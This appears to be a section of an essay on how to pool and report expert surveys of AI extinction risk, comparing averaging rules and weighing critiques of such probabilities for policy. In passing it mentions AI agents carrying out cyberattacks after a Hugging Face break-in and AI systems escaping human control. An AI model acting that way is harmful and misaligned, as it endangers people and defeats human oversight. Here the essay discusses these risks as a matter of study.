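ESPAI's extinction questions don't need curves, because everyone gives a single probability. The choice of pooling rule can matter even more there. Besides the median and the ordinary mean, also called the arithmetic mean, there is the geometric mean of odds, which takes more work. The analyst converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root for *n* answers, and converts the result back to a probability:

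pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

Here are the three rules applied to the five hypothetical answers from the first section, before and after the least worried person switches to one in a million:

| Rule | 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 60% | 0.0001%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Only the geometric mean of odds changes much with how close the low answers are to zero, and it is just as sensitive to answers near 100%. Scribner reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99% and that Elon Musk has put it at around 20%. If they mean the same event, the arithmetic mean of the two is about 60% and the geometric mean of odds gives 98%.

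The rule therefore works well only if extreme answers should be taken literally. It also fails when anyone answers 0%, because a single zero makes the pooled result zero. Many ESPAI respondents gave 0% or 100% in their forecasts of AI progress, so Adamczewski couldn't use the rule there without first replacing those answers with less extreme ones. The choice of replacement is arbitrary and has a large effect. If nine people say 5% and one says 0%, replacing the zero with 0.1% gives a pooled answer of 3.4%, while one in a million gives 1.7% and one in a billion gives 0.9%.

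Now take the graduates' two median answers for human extinction, 5% in the percentage format and 1 in 15 million in the follow-up. The arithmetic mean is about 2.5%. For the geometric mean, the odds are 1 to 19 and 1 to 14,999,999. Multiplying 19 by 14,999,999 gives about 285 million, whose square root is about 16,900, so the pooled chance is about 1 in 17,000. The same two answers produce results more than 400 times apart. (With only two answers, the median is the same as the arithmetic mean.)

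The right rule for combining the two answers depends on what they represent. If one of them is the true risk, and each is equally likely to be, the chance of extinction is 2.5%. If both distort a single belief, and the distortions multiply or divide the odds by similar factors, 1 in 17,000 is a better guess at that belief. Nobody knows which description, if either, fits the graduates.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calls means misleading when estimates span several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, but the essay emphasizes that the risk is more likely than not to be under 3%. Showing the whole range is sensible, but a decision-maker can't ignore the mean. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 30%, the lower figure is probably right, but the overall chance of catastrophe is still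 about 3%. That overall chance is the figure to use when deciding how much to spend on prevention.

No pooling rule removes a format effect. Pooling works best when people's errors partly cancel, but a format shifts most of its users' answers in the same direction. Averaging across formats would cancel the effect only if answers in one format were too high by exactly as much as answers in the other were too low. Even changing the number of people assigned to each format would change the result, without anyone changing their mind. If 60% of the weight went to the graduates' percentage answer, the geometric mean of odds would rise from 1 in 17,000 to about 1 in 4,300.

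### Should governments use the numbers?

Some critics think governments should ignore these probabilities, however carefully researchers pool them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past events, calculating it from a reliable theory, or pointing to a record of good judgement. Astronomers can use the first two for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. Forecasters of AI risk have neither comparable events nor a comparable theory.

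Narayanan and Kapoor think track records can't help either, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes overestimating rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that the first would need around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of getting the better log score, and around a trillion for the Brier score.

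Those totals depend heavily on the assumptions that the two forecasters judge different events and that only one event in a hundred has a probability below 1%. If both judged the same events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, roughly a thousand events would be enough under the log score, so researchers could find out who is good at judging rare events. That skill may not carry over to AI, however, and the objection about missing comparable events still holds there.

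*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project that aims to build a forecasting track record on questions closer to catastrophic AI risk. In it, AI systems forecast AI disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. The smaller losses will show how accurate the forecasts are. They may also be evidence about the larger losses, but no physical law connects small and large AI disasters the way one does for asteroids.

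Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government owes people a reason for restricting their freedom, and that "a forecaster said 10%" isn't one. This argument about legitimacy would apply even to an accurate forecast if the forecaster couldn't explain it. Their case that the estimates are probably too high is weaker. They list several sources of upward bias, such as people who believe in AI's power choosing to work on AI, but they set aside reasons for underestimation because, they say, the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions. That's a defensible rule for deciding whether to restrict something, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk.

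They repeated their objection to the probabilities in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, and recommended policies that would help no matter who turned out to be right about AI, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. Their view of AI has since changed. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They called for urgent action against AI cyberattacks, citing what AI agents had already done. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) described AI as transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and argued that society's resilience must become central to managing AI's risks. Kapoor and Narayanan don't appear to have withdrawn their argument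 against probabilities.

Katja Grace replies to doubts of this kind that policy rests on guesses about the future anyway. This is true, since a government that does nothing is betting that the risk is small. But many decisions need only a very rough guess. Imagine a measure that would cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth. If we count only the eight billion people alive today and value each life at $10 million, the measure is worth its cost whenever the chance of extinction is above a certain threshold:

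| Cost of the measure | Threshold | Estimates above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 80 million | 2.5%, 1 in 17,000 and 1 in 15 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 80,000 | 2.5% and 1 in 17,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 8,000 | 2.5% |

The cheapest measure passes even on the graduates' lower answer, so nobody has to settle the argument about formats before adopting it. Whether the most expensive measure passes depends on the pooling rule. Grace's reply is weakest for measures like that, and the demand for an explanation is most reasonable. She partly accepts this in the AI Impacts FAQ, where she says people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates and that further analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

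The assumption that the measure cuts the risk by a tenth is a guess too. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that limiting who can build powerful AI might make a catastrophe more likely. If we don't know whether a policy raises or lowers the risk, we can't decide whether to adopt it just by estimating the risk more accurately. Harford makes a related point with a story about a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about whether mainframes or laptops would supply it. A government likewise can't tell from a probability of extinction whether to prepare for engineered viruses or for AI systems that escape human control.

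Grace's other argument, that the survey disproves the claim that no AI researcher is worried, is stronger. Of the 2,704 people who answered ESPAI's 2023 question about HLMI's long-run effects, about 1,000 gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation was unconcerned, that's more than 5% of the roughly 18,500 researchers whose email addresses worked.

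Those 1,000 people answered in percentages, and that format could have inflated their numbers, but ESPAI also asked questions that people answered by choosing a phrase. After reading a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for and not what they want, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. These answers would be hard to explain if nobody was worried, although neither question measures fear of extinction and the summary may have persuaded some people on the spot.

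Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this. They say such estimates are mostly useful for signaling that some group of experts takes the risk seriously, and they doubt numbers are good even for that, because people interpret the same number so differently. Their advice to ignore surveys that only present aggregate numbers is aimed at governments that would treat the median as a measurement.

### What to print

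A survey report can make misreading less likely by quoting the exact wording of its questions. ESPAI's extinction questions also cover "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but headlines tend to shorten this to "extinction". Grace warns that this can mislead, because some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments and may not have been thinking of extinction.

If the survey used several question formats, the report needs to give a separate result for each, with the number of people who answered it. The report can also include a pooled figure if it states the pooling rule and the weights.

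Readers also need to see how much experts disagree. A narrow confidence interval around an average can suggest that they agree, but it shows only how precisely the survey measured that average. In Adamczewski's graphs of AI timelines, a band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole graph, so Adamczewski shades the middle half and suggests describing that range in words. For example, the combined forecast gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, but a quarter of experts put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

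The share of people above a set threshold is useful because it needs no pooling rule and a few extreme answers can't distort it. For small risks, the thresholds should go down in powers of ten, such as 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Researchers also have to state whether the share includes people whose answer is exactly on the threshold. Grace and colleagues' preprint describes the same shares as "greater than 10%" in one place and "10% or higher" in another. Because so many people choose round numbers, the difference could be large.

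For ESPAI's general extinction question in 2023, a short report might look like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| Event | "Future AI advances" cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" |
| Deadline | None |
| Respondents | 1,321 AI researchers (15% of those contacted took the survey) |
| Format | Percentage |
| Median and mean | 5% and 16.2% |
| Spread | At least a quarter of respondents gave 19% or more |
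| Share giving 10% or more | 47% |
| Version about losing control of AI | Median 10%, and 51% gave 10% or more |
| Version with a 100-year deadline | Median 5%, and 41% gave 10% or more |
| 1-in-X format | Not tested |

Publishing anonymized individual answers would let readers apply whichever pooling rule they prefer. Adamczewski could compare the mean with the median only because the ESPAI data were available, and has published new code for the analysis. The earlier code had to be run by hand, part by part, in an undocumented order.
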